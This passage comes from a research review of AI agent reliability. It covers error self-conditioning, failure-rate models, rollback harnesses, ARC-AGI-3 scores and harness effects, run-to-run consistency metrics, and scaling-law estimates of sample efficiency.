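To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones, made a chosen share of them wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the right number to its previous total, even if that total was wrong, so an earlier mistake did not automatically make the new answer wrong. Accuracy still fell as the share of wrong answers in the history rose, which is called the self-conditioning effect. They suggest this happens because models learn to predict how a text is likely to continue,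 and a history full of mistakes is likely to continue with another mistake.

When the history contained no errors, accuracy at turn 100 improved with model size, and models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect. Size had therefore largely solved the problem of working with a long record. But the accuracy of these large models also fell when the history contained errors. A possible reason is that larger models are better at picking up patterns from their context, including from bad examples as well as good ones.

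With reasoning mode on, Qwen3 models were about as accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all right. Their reasoning did not refer back to those answers, which may explain the result. Another possible explanation is that reinforcement learning had trained these models to reach a correct result instead of a plausible continuation. When Sinha and colleagues only prompted ordinary models to reason step by step, earlier errors still lowered later accuracy.

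Asking models to check their previous total at each turn helped the Gemma3 models early on, but the checks filled up their context sooner, and accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 reasoning models gained almost nothing. They often failed at the check, sometimes because they made new arithmetic mistakes.

A simpler remedy was a sliding window, which keeps only the most recent turns in the model's context. The smaller the window, the longer Gemma3 with 12 billion parameters kept going. This works because the model needs only the latest total from earlier turns. An invoice agent with a short window would no longer see its old mistakes, but it might also lose the credit note that proves one of them.

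It is less clear how much self-conditioning matters in ordinary agent work. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures from three agent benchmarks and estimated that something similar occurred in 20% of failures on GAIA (research questions), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in a text world). These included cases where the agent noticed a failure but blamed the wrong cause. But an agent may repeat a mistake only because it can't think of anything else to try, and annotations of failed runs can't rule this out.

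### Which part of a long task goes wrong?

Keeping a running total takes several skills, so a wrong total does not show which one failed. Serval (2026) scored these skills separately in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*. A Qwen3 model with 8 billion parameters and no reasoning mode processed 400 ledger records, one per message. It had to number each record, add two figures and flag any record it had seen before.

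Over 20 runs, the model never misnumbered a record, and its rate of mistakes in processing the current record stayed roughly level, but its memory for old records deteriorated. The chance of a first mistake in spotting duplicates was 0.19% per step before step 200 and 1.1% afterward. Part of this rise came from the test's design, because only the later records could repeat something from 150 or 300 steps earlier. But the model also began to flag new records as duplicates, which it had hardly ever done before.

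Serval then changed one number in the model's record so that the count was 10 too high. In all 20 runs, the model continued from the wrong number. It could have recounted the records, but nothing prompted it to, and its instructions were to continue from its previous number. When every later message began with the correct count, the model returned to that count within two steps in all 20 runs.

A single reminder worked less well when the disturbance continued. Serval placed a block of irrelevant text before every record, which caused counting errors in 15 of 20 runs within 200 steps. An exact reminder before each record prevented all of these errors. When the model got only one reminder, after its first error, it returned to the right count for at least five steps in 8 of 15 runs, but went wrong again in 4 of those 8. Some of these relapses may have been new errors, because the irrelevant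 text continued after the reminder.

The reminders came from a program that always had the correct count. An invoice agent has no such source for most of what it needs to track, although it can check the balance against a supplier's statement.

### Would a falling failure rate show that agents recover?

If errors make further errors more likely, an agent's chance of failing should rise as a run goes on. Success rates on short and long tasks seem to show it falling instead, but they are weak evidence for or against recovery.

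Under the half-life model that Ord proposed in 2025, an agent has the same chance $\lambda$ of failing in each minute that a human would need. Its chance of completing a task of $t$ minutes is $S(t)$, and $t_p$ is the task length at which it succeeds with probability $p$:

$$S(t) = e^{-\lambda t}, \qquad t_p = \frac{\ln(1/p)}{\lambda}$$

The failure rate $\lambda$ cancels out when one horizon is divided by another:

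$$\frac{t_{80\%}}{t_{50\%}} = \frac{\ln(1/0.8)}{\ln(1/0.5)} = \frac{0.223}{0.693} \approx 0.32$$

So an agent that completes half of its ten-hour tasks should complete 80% of tasks that take a little over three hours. For 99% reliability, the tasks would have to be shorter than nine minutes. Sinha and colleagues derive the same relation with task length measured in steps instead of minutes.

If an agent repairs the same share of its errors throughout a task, this ratio doesn't change. For example, repairing 90% of errors makes every horizon ten times as long, so the ratio is still 0.32. A constant failure rate is therefore compatible with frequent recovery, which weakens Ord's original inference that agents were poor at recovering from errors.

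A falling rate needs one more parameter. The usual choice is the Weibull curve, where $c$ sets the time scale and $\kappa$ the shape:

$$S(t) = e^{-(t/c)^{\kappa}}, \qquad \frac{t_{80\%}}{t_{50\%}} \approx 0.32^{1/\kappa}$$

The failure rate stays constant during a task if $\kappa$ is 1 and falls as the task goes on if $\kappa$ is smaller. According to Zhao, Hamilton's fits gave values between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for humans. At those values, the 80% horizon would be 15–28% of the 50% horizon for the models and about 5% for humans. Ord points out that agents with a falling failure rate do better than the half-life model predicts on tasks longer than their 50% horizon and worse on shorter ones.

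If the rate does fall within a task, agents may be getting better at recovery, for instance because they have learned how the code works or have written tests that expose mistakes. But the rate would also fall for an agent that never repaired anything if its riskiest decisions, such as how to interpret the instructions, came early.

The failure rate can rise even when an agent recovers from errors. In the model by Wang and colleagues, every run starts without errors and can fail only after an error has contaminated it. The chance of failure is therefore zero at the first step and then climbs, however good the agent is at repair. Zhao points out that a mix of easy and hard tasks can by itself produce a falling curve. For both reasons, the shape of the curve is poor evidence about recovery.

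### Faults that the agent cannot fix

An agent may get a clear error message and still be unable to do anything about it. Snorkel AI's figures for coding agents show how much depends on the type of fault:

| Type of error | Share recovered |
|---|---|
| Missing permission to run a file | 96% |
| Command-line errors overall | 85% |
| Program crash from a memory fault | 41% |
| Network errors overall | 35% |
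| Failure to find a server's address | 16% |

The error message for a missing permission shows what is wrong, and one standard command fixes it. The message for a missing server address can be just as clear, but the cause usually lies in infrastructure the agent doesn't control. Snorkel AI counted only 38 missing-address errors, so the 16% recovery rate amounts to about six recoveries.

Agents can sometimes work around a fault they can't fix. For example, when the system's tool for managing background services was unavailable, agents started the program directly, and they recovered from every error of this type.

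Deleted information is harder to work around. In Dokme and colleagues' personal-app tasks, models with a repair plan restored a deleted record in only 2 of 60 runs, although the researchers had shown that each record could be restored.

Agents may be less likely to know a fix for a rare error than for a common one. Many programmers have written about how to fix a missing permission, and a model can learn the standard fix from what they wrote. Few people, if any, have written about one supplier's private discount code. Consistent with this, Snorkel AI found that the most frequent errors were often the most recoverable, while network errors were rare and usually went unrepaired. But it counted how often errors occurred in its own runs, not how often they appeared in the models' training data, and network errors may be hard to repair because the agent can't control their cause.

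Other errors become permanent as soon as the agent makes them. Dokme and colleagues checked at successive steps of 30 recorded runs on tool-use tasks whether the error was still repairable. In nine runs, they could identify the exact action that made repair impossible. Each time it was the wrong action itself, so quicker detection would not have saved those runs. In 14 others, repair did not depend on quicker detection because the error was still repairable at the end of the run.

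### How rollback works

A harness can make more errors reversible by saving the state of the task before each step. Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentRewind*, built a system that does this for agents working on files:

1. Each time the model makes a decision, the harness saves a checkpoint, which contains the model's context and the state of the files in its workspace.
2. When the agent judges that it is stuck, it asks to rewind. The harness shows it a list of checkpoints, with a summary of what happened after each one.
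3. The agent picks a checkpoint and writes a note about the attempt it is abandoning, such as which ideas turned out to be wrong and what to try instead.
4. The harness restores the files and the context to that checkpoint and adds the note to the context, along with any notes from earlier rewinds.
5. The agent continues from there.

One test task shows why the choice of checkpoint matters. GPT-5.4 mini had to repair a software library for reading astronomical images, then catalogue a set of image files. Six of the files were deliberately corrupt and had to stay unchanged. The agent repaired the library but ran the catalogue program in the wrong mode, which overwrote the six files.

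Without rollback, the agent made new corrupt files, but their contents did not match the originals. When the harness reset everything after each failure, the agent got the originals back but lost its repairs to the library, and none of its 26 restarts met all the requirements. With AgentRewind, the agent returned to the moment before it ran the catalogue program, kept the repairs, and used its note to help choose the right mode.

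Rollback raised GPT-5.4's success rate from 62.2% to 87.8% on MettleBench, a set of 82 engineering tasks that Zhuang and colleagues assembled. They also took 50 stuck runs and let the agent continue from each with and without rollback. The agent completed 30% with rollback and 8% without.

The gain was much smaller on Terminal-Bench 2.0, an existing benchmark, where success rose from 78.7% to 83.1%. MettleBench is well suited to rollback because many of its tasks involve operations that ordinary tools can't reverse. Its test program also reported which requirement the agent had missed after each failed submission. An agent that misbooked a credit note without triggering an error would get no such message and might never ask to rewind.

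Partial rollback can be worse than none. When Zhuang and colleagues restored the context but not the files, success on MettleBench was 43.9%, compared with 62.2% without rollback. The agent had to work with files altered by steps no longer in its record. Restoring both but leaving out the note gave 51.2%, probably because the agent tended to repeat the same mistakes.

*Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a method, Rollback-Induced Reflection, that doesn't rely only on the agent to realise that it is stuck. A reviewer, which is the same language model in a different role, also inspects the run every four to eight steps, or sooner if the last review found signs of trouble. If the reviewer decides on a rollback, the system narrows the search to the part of the run that probably contains the cause, then picks the latest checkpoint at which the obstacle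 is absent, to preserve as much good work as possible.

Yu and colleagues' method is also stricter than AgentRewind about what the agent may carry over from an abandoned attempt. AgentRewind keeps a free-form note, whereas Yu and colleagues keep a memory with four parts: the goal, facts about the environment, milestones from past attempts and a diagnosis of the latest failure. The memory leaves out the current state of the task because a rollback can make that information false. For example, negative totals would still mark credit notes after a rollback, but the credit note might no longer be in the ledger.

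Yu and colleagues tested their method with three models on ALFWorld, GAIA and ScienceWorld, which simulates science experiments. Averaged over the three benchmarks, it beat the best alternative by 3.04 to 6.57 percentage points, depending on the model. It lost in one of the nine pairings of model and benchmark. The strongest model did slightly better on GAIA with Reflexion, an older method that gives the agent written lessons but does not restore an earlier state.

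Rolling back the state and keeping the lessons worked much better together than separately. On ScienceWorld, a plain agent using DeepSeek-V3 succeeded 67.9% of the time. Lessons alone raised this to 70.5% and rollback alone to 69.4%, while the full method reached 76.8%.

Rollback fixed a larger share of failures with the two stronger models than with the weakest. The plain agents' average success rates were 39.2%, 62.9% and 71.9% with the three models, and the full method eliminated 13%, 18% and 16% of their failures, respectively.

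Neither method can reverse what has happened outside the environment the harness controls. AgentRewind restores only the files in the workspace and does not undo network requests or calls to other services. Rollback could make an outside error worse. If the invoice agent pays the supplier and then rewinds to a point before the payment, its ledger and context no longer show that it has paid. Unless its note includes the payment, it may pay again.

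### What happens in everyday use

An agent may be able to offset an action it can't reverse, for example by asking a supplier for a refund. Software engineers call this compensation. In *Exercised, Rarely Recovered*, Hapuarachchi (2026) looked for compensation and seven other recovery mechanisms in 38 harnesses and runtimes (software that keeps agents running over long periods) and 12 research prototypes. Six of the prototypes at least described a form of compensation, including three that had tested one, but none of the harnesses and runtimes offered it for agents' external actions.

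Hapuarachchi also found 128 public reports of people using a recovery mechanism in real work. The run recovered fully in 19 and partially in 54. Recovery failed in 45, and the outcome was unclear in 10. All 128 reports concerned the harnesses and runtimes rather than the prototypes.

Mechanisms that restore an earlier state had the worst record. Resuming from a checkpoint led to full recovery in 1 of 27 reports, and rollback in 1 of 15. Some rollbacks undid too much or too little. When a user of the coding agent Aider undid a bad edit, they also lost their own uncommitted work. The revert function in Kilo Code, another coding agent, undid the main agent's edits but not its helper agents' edits.

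Logs had the best results, with 7 full recoveries in 25 reports and no outright failures. But in these cases a person read the log, worked out the problem and repaired the run, so the results are weak evidence of how well agents recover by themselves.

These figures don't measure how often recovery works, because for 98 of the 128 reports the only evidence from users was a GitHub issue, and people mostly file issues when something breaks. If recovery worked in 9,500 of 10,000 attempts, and users reported one failure in ten but only one success in a thousand, the public record would contain about 50 failures and 10 successes. Only about 16% of the reports would describe a recovery, close to the 15% that Hapuarachchi found, even though recovery worked 95% of the time.

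The review also counts at most one report for each mechanism in each system, so a mechanism that thousands of people use every day has the same weight as one that a single person tried once.

Reporting bias could also affect the comparison between mechanisms. A user who loses a day's work to a rollback has reason to file an issue about rollback, but one who finds nothing helpful in a log will probably file an issue about the original fault, so the log's failure isn't counted.

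## Do stronger models cope better with unfamiliar situations?

An agent that handles a new case correctly the first time has no error to recover from. The clearest evidence that newer models are better at this comes from ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games without instructions, where the best score rose from 0.50% in March 2026 to 62.7% in September. Accuracy has also risen on more ordinary tasks, but an agent that solves a task on one run still often fails it on the next.

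### How ARC-AGI-3 works

*ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes games on a 64 by 64 grid of coloured cells. At each turn the agent sees the grid and takes one action. Depending on the game, it can press one of up to five keys, click on a cell or undo its last action. The prompt contains an instruction to win, but no explanation of what the keys do or what counts as winning.

The agent has to find this out by acting. It might press a key, see a block move, and guess that the block must reach a matching outline. If the level doesn't end when the block gets there, the guess was wrong. The first level of each game is easy and introduces the basic rules, which later levels combine with new ones.

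The designers tried to make the games new to every player. They left out words, numbers and familiar symbols, and relied only on basic ideas, such as that objects persist and can collide. They also compared pairs of games. If one program could solve both games and was at most half as long as the two separate solutions combined, the games were probably too similar.

The foundation published 25 of the 135 games as a demonstration and keeps 55 fully private for its competition. It uses the other 55, the semi-private set, to test commercial models, which carries a small risk of leaks because the games pass through the model providers' systems. The private games are harder than the public ones and have mostly different rules, so practice on the public set should be of limited help.

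Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept only the games that at least two of them finished. Its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore does not mean that everyone can. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would score 48% on the public games.

### How a level is scored

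The score compares the agent's number of actions, $a$, with a human baseline, $h$, which is roughly the median among the testers who finished the level:

$$S = \min\left(1.15, \frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

Suppose the baseline for a level is 20 actions. An agent that takes 20 actions scores 100%, one that takes 25 scores 64%, and one that takes 40 scores 25%. One that takes 100 would score 4%, and the test ends at about that point because it allows only five times the human median number of actions.

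Mistakes lower the score even when the agent repairs them. If it takes five actions in the wrong direction, undoes all five and then finishes in 20 more, it has used 30 actions and scores 44%. Reasoning doesn't count as an action, so the agent can think for any length of time before each one.

Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the score and the last for 5/15. An agent that matches the human baseline on the first three levels and gets stuck on the fourth scores 40%. Very efficient play on some levels can make up for slow play on others, but the foundation caps the score for a game at the weighted share of levels the agent completed.

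### From 0.50% to 62.7%

When the foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest score of any model, 0.50% on the semi-private games, according to the paper's April revision. An agent could get that score by finishing only the first level of every five-level game, using about 3.7 times as many actions as the human baseline.

In July, ARC Prize reported a score of 30.16% for Claude Opus 5. In September, it reported 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. An agent would get that score by finishing every level with 26% more actions than the baseline. OpenAI's earlier models GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 0.4% and 7.8%, respectively.

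Astra kept compact notes on each game, recording where objects were, what each control did and which moves it planned next. In a separate set-up that let it run code, it wrote small programs to help it play. For a maze game with guards and moving patrols, one program found routes, others modelled combat and the patrols, and another compared Astra's predictions with what happened on the grid. This comparison can catch errors without an error message, because a failed prediction shows that the agent has misunderstood a rule.

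It is uncertain how unfamiliar the games were to Astra. The foundation believes that some models' scores on the two earlier ARC-AGI benchmarks came partly from training on similar puzzles. Gemini 3, for instance, used the benchmark's number code for colours in its reasoning, although the prompt did not mention the code or the benchmark. A developer could also generate thousands of games like those in ARC-AGI-3 and train a model on them. The scores alone can't show whether OpenAI did so.

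### Why the same model also scored 99.9%

The 62.7% comes from ARC Prize's Standard harness, a minimal interface that is the same for every provider. Astra scored 99.9% on the same games in the Provider Adapter harness, which uses a provider's own tools for managing context.

The two harnesses differ in what the agent can remember. In July, OpenAI found that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. GPT-5.6 Sol could see its past moves and the brief notes it wrote with them, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out much of the game again at each turn. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest moves.

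OpenAI then kept the reasoning and replaced the cut-off with compaction, which summarises a long history so that the agent can continue from the summary. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it wrote about a sixth as much text. OpenAI had an interest in a better score for its own model, but ARC Prize's results for Astra point the same way:

| Astra's reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
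|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

In the Standard harness, Astra did better with no private reasoning than with a little. This may be because, without private reasoning, it reasoned more in its visible replies, which the harness kept.

An agent in an unfamiliar situation can't rely on what it learned in training, so it has to remember what it finds out. If it forgets that the red key opens the gate, it has to discover this again. Trimming the record helped in the running-total task that Sinha and colleagues used, but here the agent needs the record of its discoveries, even though it may also contain its mistakes.

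Both the model and the harness made a large difference to the scores of Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol. After Astra's release, many reports compared its 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrected this comparison, which TNW had also made, but the title overstates the harness's role. Sol had much the same memory aids in OpenAI's test and reached only 38.3%, on easier games. In the Standard harness, Astra scored 55 points more than Sol.

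With the Provider Adapter, Astra at maximum effort took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected even models that could solve the games to need far more exploration than people. It now says that frontier models generally play a game about as efficiently as humans once they understand it.

A harness designed around particular games is less informative. Duke University researchers built one around three public games, and its benefits did not carry over reliably to others. With this harness, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another.

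### Solving a task once and solving it every time

A company needs to know whether an agent will handle the next credit note correctly, and an average score may not answer that. Researchers therefore run the same task several times and report two numbers. The first, pass@k, is the share of tasks that the agent solves in at least one of $k$ runs. The second, pass^k, is the share that it solves in all $k$. If the agent has a chance $p$ of solving a task on each run, and the runs are independent, then for that task

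$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k, \qquad \text{pass\textasciicircum}k = p^k$$

Two agents could both succeed in 60% of runs on the same ten unusual documents. Agent A might always get the same six right and the other four wrong, while Agent B has a 60% chance of getting each one right.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Average success | 60% | 60% |
| Solved in at least one of five runs | 60% | 99% |
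| Solved in all five runs | 60% | 8% |

Agent B can solve nearly everything given enough attempts, but a company gains little from this unless it can tell which attempt was right. With agent A, the company can learn which four documents to give to a person.

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measured this kind of steadiness in 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They tested the models on GAIA's research questions and on 26 airline customer-service tasks from τ-bench, in which agents change bookings and issue refunds for simulated customers. They left out the other 24 airline tasks because those contained errors.

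Their twelve metrics fall into four groups. Consistency measures whether repeated runs have the same outcome, similar actions and similar costs. Robustness measures whether accuracy holds up when conditions change. Predictability measures whether the agent's stated confidence matches its results, and safety measures how often the agent breaks rules and how much harm this could do.

Outcome consistency, the metric closest to the question here, is calculated for each task from the share of runs that succeed, $\hat p$:

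$$C = (2\hat p - 1)^2$$

A task's consistency score is 1 if all its runs succeed or all fail, and 0 if half succeed. The first version of the study, from February, mistakenly gave a task 0 whenever some runs succeeded and others failed. The researchers corrected this in the final version after readers noticed it, so the two versions' consistency scores aren't comparable.

### Did reliability rise with accuracy?

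Rabanser and colleagues conclude that large gains in accuracy have brought only small gains in reliability. Their results page, Princeton HAL's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, shows more varied results for Google's models. The figures below are averages over the two benchmarks.

| | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 52.8% | 80.0% | 62.2% | 79.1% |
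| Same outcome across runs | 0.73 | 0.85 | 0.69 | 0.81 |
| Same order of actions | 0.67 | 0.63 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Robustness to tool faults | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Robustness to rewording | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
| Telling successes from failures | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.71 | 0.65 |

The newer models reached the same outcome more often, but the steps they took varied more. The study's overall consistency score combines outcomes, actions and costs, so it rose only from 0.73 to 0.77 in the Flash line. On GAIA alone, Princeton HAL's *Provider* page for Google shows the overall score rising from 0.70 to 0.75 and accuracy from 46.7% to 79.2%. The order in which an agent opens files might matter to an auditor, but it may not matter to a company that wants its credit notes booked correctly.

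To test robustness, Rabanser and colleagues made tools fail 20% of the time, changed data formats and field names, and reworded each instruction in five ways. They divided each model's accuracy under each change by its ordinary accuracy. Most models lost little when tools failed or formats changed, but rewording still lowered many models' scores. Gemini 3.5 Flash kept 90% of its accuracy after rewording, so it completed roughly 72% of the reworded tasks, compared with about 40% for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

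These are mild forms of unfamiliarity. A date that changes from "2025-01-15" to "Jan 15, 2025" may break a simple program, but both formats are common in a language model's training data.

The last row of the table gives the chance that an agent is more confident about a task it solved than about one it failed, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Both newer Gemini models scored lower than the older ones. Their remaining failures may be harder to recognise, much as the errors that stronger models still make may be harder to repair. This matters for rare cases because an agent that can't tell when it is likely to fail can't judge when to ask a person for help.

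### Consistent success and consistent failure

A model that always fails a task gets the same outcome consistency score as one that always succeeds. Princeton HAL's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and the matching pages for GPT-5.2 and Claude 3 Haiku give enough data to calculate how many tasks each model solved every time, which shows how much this matters. The paper describes five runs per task, but the figures on these pages fit three runs exactly. For example, 79.5% is 62 of 78 runs.

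| Model | Accuracy | Outcome consistency | Tasks solved at least once | Tasks solved every time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.5% | 0.761 | 8–10 of 26 | 1–3 of 26 |
| GPT-5.2 | 60.3% | 0.795 | 18–19 of 26 | 12–13 of 26 |
| GPT-5.5 | 79.5% | 0.829 | 23–24 of 26 | 18–19 of 26 |

Claude 3 Haiku was nearly as consistent as GPT-5.5, but mostly because it failed the same tasks repeatedly. From GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, outcome consistency barely changed, but the number of tasks solved every time rose by about half. On these tasks, that number grew at least as fast as the average success rate.

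Part of that gain may come from reasoning effort rather than the newer generation, since this GPT-5.2 is not the medium-reasoning version that Rabanser and colleagues also tested. With only 26 tasks, a few lucky runs could also change the result.

The results on GAIA are less encouraging. GPT-5.5 answered 62.8% of the questions correctly, according to Princeton HAL's *Agent* page for that model. Its average outcome consistency across both benchmarks implies a consistency of about 0.59 on GAIA, so its result varied between runs on at least two-fifths of the questions. Princeton HAL found GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 no more reliable on GAIA than their predecessors. GAIA's questions are open-ended and require searching the web, so a small difference in the first search can lead two runs to take different steps afterward.

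Results from Toloka, a commercial source, also suggest that repeated success lags. In *Agents don't have a capability problem. They have a comprehension problem*, the best of 18 models, GPT-5.5, solved 52% of routine business tasks in all five runs. *GPT-5.6 got smarter then it kept acting* reports that the newer GPT-5.6 did worse than GPT-5.5 on matched tasks. Toloka sells data and testing services to AI developers, so it benefits if companies think agents need more of both.

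### Why new games and repeated runs give different pictures

A rapid rise in average success can coexist with a slow rise in consistency. Suppose a model gets steadily better at one kind of task:

| Chance of success per run | Solved in all five runs | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.001% | 0.64 |
| 50% | 3% | 0.00 |
| 80% | 33% | 0.36 |
| 95% | 77% | 0.81 |
| 99% | 95% | 0.96 |

When a model's chance of solving a task rises from 10% to 80%, its chance of solving it five times in a row rises to only about a third. Its results first become less consistent, because it goes from failing nearly every time to succeeding half the time. Across many tasks, some move from "never" to "sometimes" while others move from "sometimes" to "always", so the share with mixed results may stay about the same. GPT-5.2 had mixed results on six τ-bench tasks and GPT-5.5 on five.

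The two sets of results also cover different models. GPT-5.5, among the newest models in the reliability study, scored just 0.4% on ARC-AGI-3. The study doesn't include Claude Opus 5 or Astra, which made the big gains on new games, so it provides little evidence about them.

Astra may be much more consistent from run to run. With the Provider Adapter, it scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at every level of reasoning effort, which would be unlikely if it often solved a game on one run and failed it on the next. But these scores come from different effort levels rather than repeated runs at the same level, and success in these games may not carry over to customer service or web research.

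Rabanser and colleagues point out that models with the same accuracy can differ in reliability. In their tracker, GPT-5.5 averages 71.1% accuracy with an outcome consistency of 0.71, while the top-ranked model averages 74.6% with 0.83. One could argue that reliability will improve as models do, since a model that never failed would be perfectly consistent, but they reply that current models are far from perfect. The τ-bench results fit the argument better, since the more accurate model also had more tasks that it solved on every attempt.

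### What about rare cases from real work?

ARC-AGI-3 measures how well an agent learns the rules of an invented world. The worlds are small, the same action in the same state always has the same effect, and each level has a definite end. They are designed so that outside knowledge doesn't help. But handling an unusual invoice takes mostly ordinary accounting knowledge, and the difficulty is noticing the one detail that makes the document different. An agent could be good at one of these tasks and poor at the other.

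The agent can also experiment freely in a game, where it can press every key to see what happens and loses a few points for a wrong move. If an invoice agent tests what a discount code means by paying a supplier, it spends real money.

The tasks in GAIA and τ-bench are closer to office work, but they are not a sample of the rare cases a company encounters. Rabanser and colleagues varied the wording, formats and tools, but not the task itself. A direct test would take unusual cases from a company's records, keep them out of training data, and run an agent on each one many times alongside ordinary cases.

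Such a test would need many runs and many cases. If an agent booked one credit note correctly in 30 runs out of 30, its true success rate on that document would be at least 90%, with 95% confidence. But those runs would be weak evidence of how it would handle the next credit note, which may have a different layout or come from a different supplier.

The severity of each failure would matter too. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most agent failures are harmless but a few are catastrophic, and recommends that tests of agents that act on outside systems also cover recoverability. None of the twelve metrics measures recoverability directly. Robustness to tool faults comes closest, but it is based on whether the agent completes the task, and Dokme and colleagues found that an agent can complete a task and still leave a duplicate payment behind.

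## How many examples does a stronger model need to learn something new?

Larger models usually improve more from the same examples, although the advantage seems to level off as models grow. The best evidence comes from experiments that trained models of several sizes on the same maths problems or travel-planning tasks. Some better-known results, such as a maths model that doubled its score after training on a single problem, show only that a few examples were enough for one particular model. Those gains may also come more from drawing out abilities the model already had than from learning new ones.

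### How much data could a bigger model save?

In pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, a model learns to predict text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained several hundred models and fitted a formula for the loss, often called the Chinchilla formula after one of those models:

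$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

Here $N$ is the number of parameters (the model's weights), $D$ is the number of training tokens, and $E$ is the loss that would remain with unlimited model size and data. The second term is the extra loss from having a finite model, and the third is the extra loss from having finite data.

A bigger model has a smaller second term, so it can reach the same loss with less data. But the second term can't fall below zero, which limits the saving. To find the limit, start from a compute-optimal model, meaning one with the lowest loss for its computing budget. The computation needed is roughly proportional to $N \times D$. At the optimum, 1% more parameters and 1% more data must therefore lower the loss by the same amount:

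$$a\,\frac{A}{N^{a}} = b\,\frac{B}{D^{b}}$$

The size term is then $b/a$ times the data term. An infinitely large model has no size term, so it reaches the same loss with a smaller amount of data $D'$ when its data term equals the other model's two terms together:

$$\frac{B}{D'^{\,b}} = \left(1 + \frac{b}{a}\right)\frac{B}{D^{b}} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{D}{D'} = \left(1 + \frac{b}{a}\right)^{1/b}$$

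With the published exponents, $a = 0.34$ and $b = 0.28$, the infinitely large model needs about 8.5 times less data. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed the underlying data from the paper's figures. They report that the published formula fitted those data poorly and that the exponents should be about 0.35 and 0.37, which lowers the maximum saving to a factor of 7.

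| Model size, relative to compute-optimal | Data saved, published exponents | Data saved, corrected exponents |
|---|---|---|
| 10 times larger | 3.7 times | 3.5 times |
| 100 times larger | 6.0 times | 5.2 times |
| Infinitely large | 8.5 times | 7.0 times |

By this formula, making a model larger could not by itself close the roughly thousandfold gap between the amount of text GPT-3 needed and the amount a person reads. GPT-3 was already larger than optimal for its data, so making it larger would have helped even less. Better data or a better training method could reduce the amount of text needed by more, because either could change the constants in the formula.

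The limit applies to total sample efficiency, not marginal efficiency, because $D$ counts every token since the start of training and $L$ is an average over all kinds of text. A large model might need one example to learn a supplier's new discount code, and a small model might need 50. The average loss would hardly change in either case, because the code appears in almost no text.

### Reinforcement learning on maths problems

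*Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Tan, Geng and colleagues, 2025) measured how much a trained model gains from further data, which is closer to what the developer wants to know. The models came from the Qwen2.5 family and had 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. They were all trained further on the same set of more than 50,000 maths problems, which ranged from easy to hard.

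For each problem, the model writes a group of answers, and a program marks each one right or wrong. Training then makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Tan and colleagues tracked the failure rate $L$ on 500 problems that they had kept out of training, and found that it fell with the number of training problems $D$ roughly as follows:

$$\log L = -k(N)\,\log D + E(N), \qquad k(N) = \frac{K}{1 + N_0/N}$$

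The exponent $k$ is the model's learning efficiency. It rises with model size $N$ but never exceeds $K$. For the base models, which had not yet had training to follow instructions, one fit gave $K = 0.163$ and $N_0 = 17$ billion. These values imply the following:

| Parameters | Learning efficiency $k$ | Drop in failure rate when data double | Data needed to cut failures by a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
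| 3 billion | 0.024 | 1.7% | 74 times as much |
| 7 billion | 0.048 | 3.2% | 9.2 times |
| 14 billion | 0.074 | 5.0% | 4.2 times |
| 32 billion | 0.106 | 7.1% | 2.7 times |
| 72 billion | 0.132 | 8.7% | 2.2 times |
| Limit | 0.163 | 10.7% | 1.9 times |

The larger models also scored higher both before and after training. After training, the 7-billion-parameter model solved 33.8% of the held-out problems, and the 72-billion-parameter model solved 60.7%.

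The levelling off is less certain than the advantage of size. A formula of this shape has to level off somewhere, and only one Qwen model had more than 32 billion parameters. Tan and colleagues fitted the formula to the models up to 32 billion and predicted the 72-billion model's results well, which supports the levelling off. But when they fitted it to the early part of each model's training instead, they got a limit $K$ of 0.135.

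Llama 3 models followed the same pattern but learned more slowly than Qwen2.5 models. According to the fits for instruction-trained versions, Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters needs about 4.1 times as much data to cut its failures by a tenth, while Qwen2.5 needs 2.7 times as much at 72 billion parameters and 3.7 times at 32 billion. What a model learned before this stage can therefore matter more than doubling its size.

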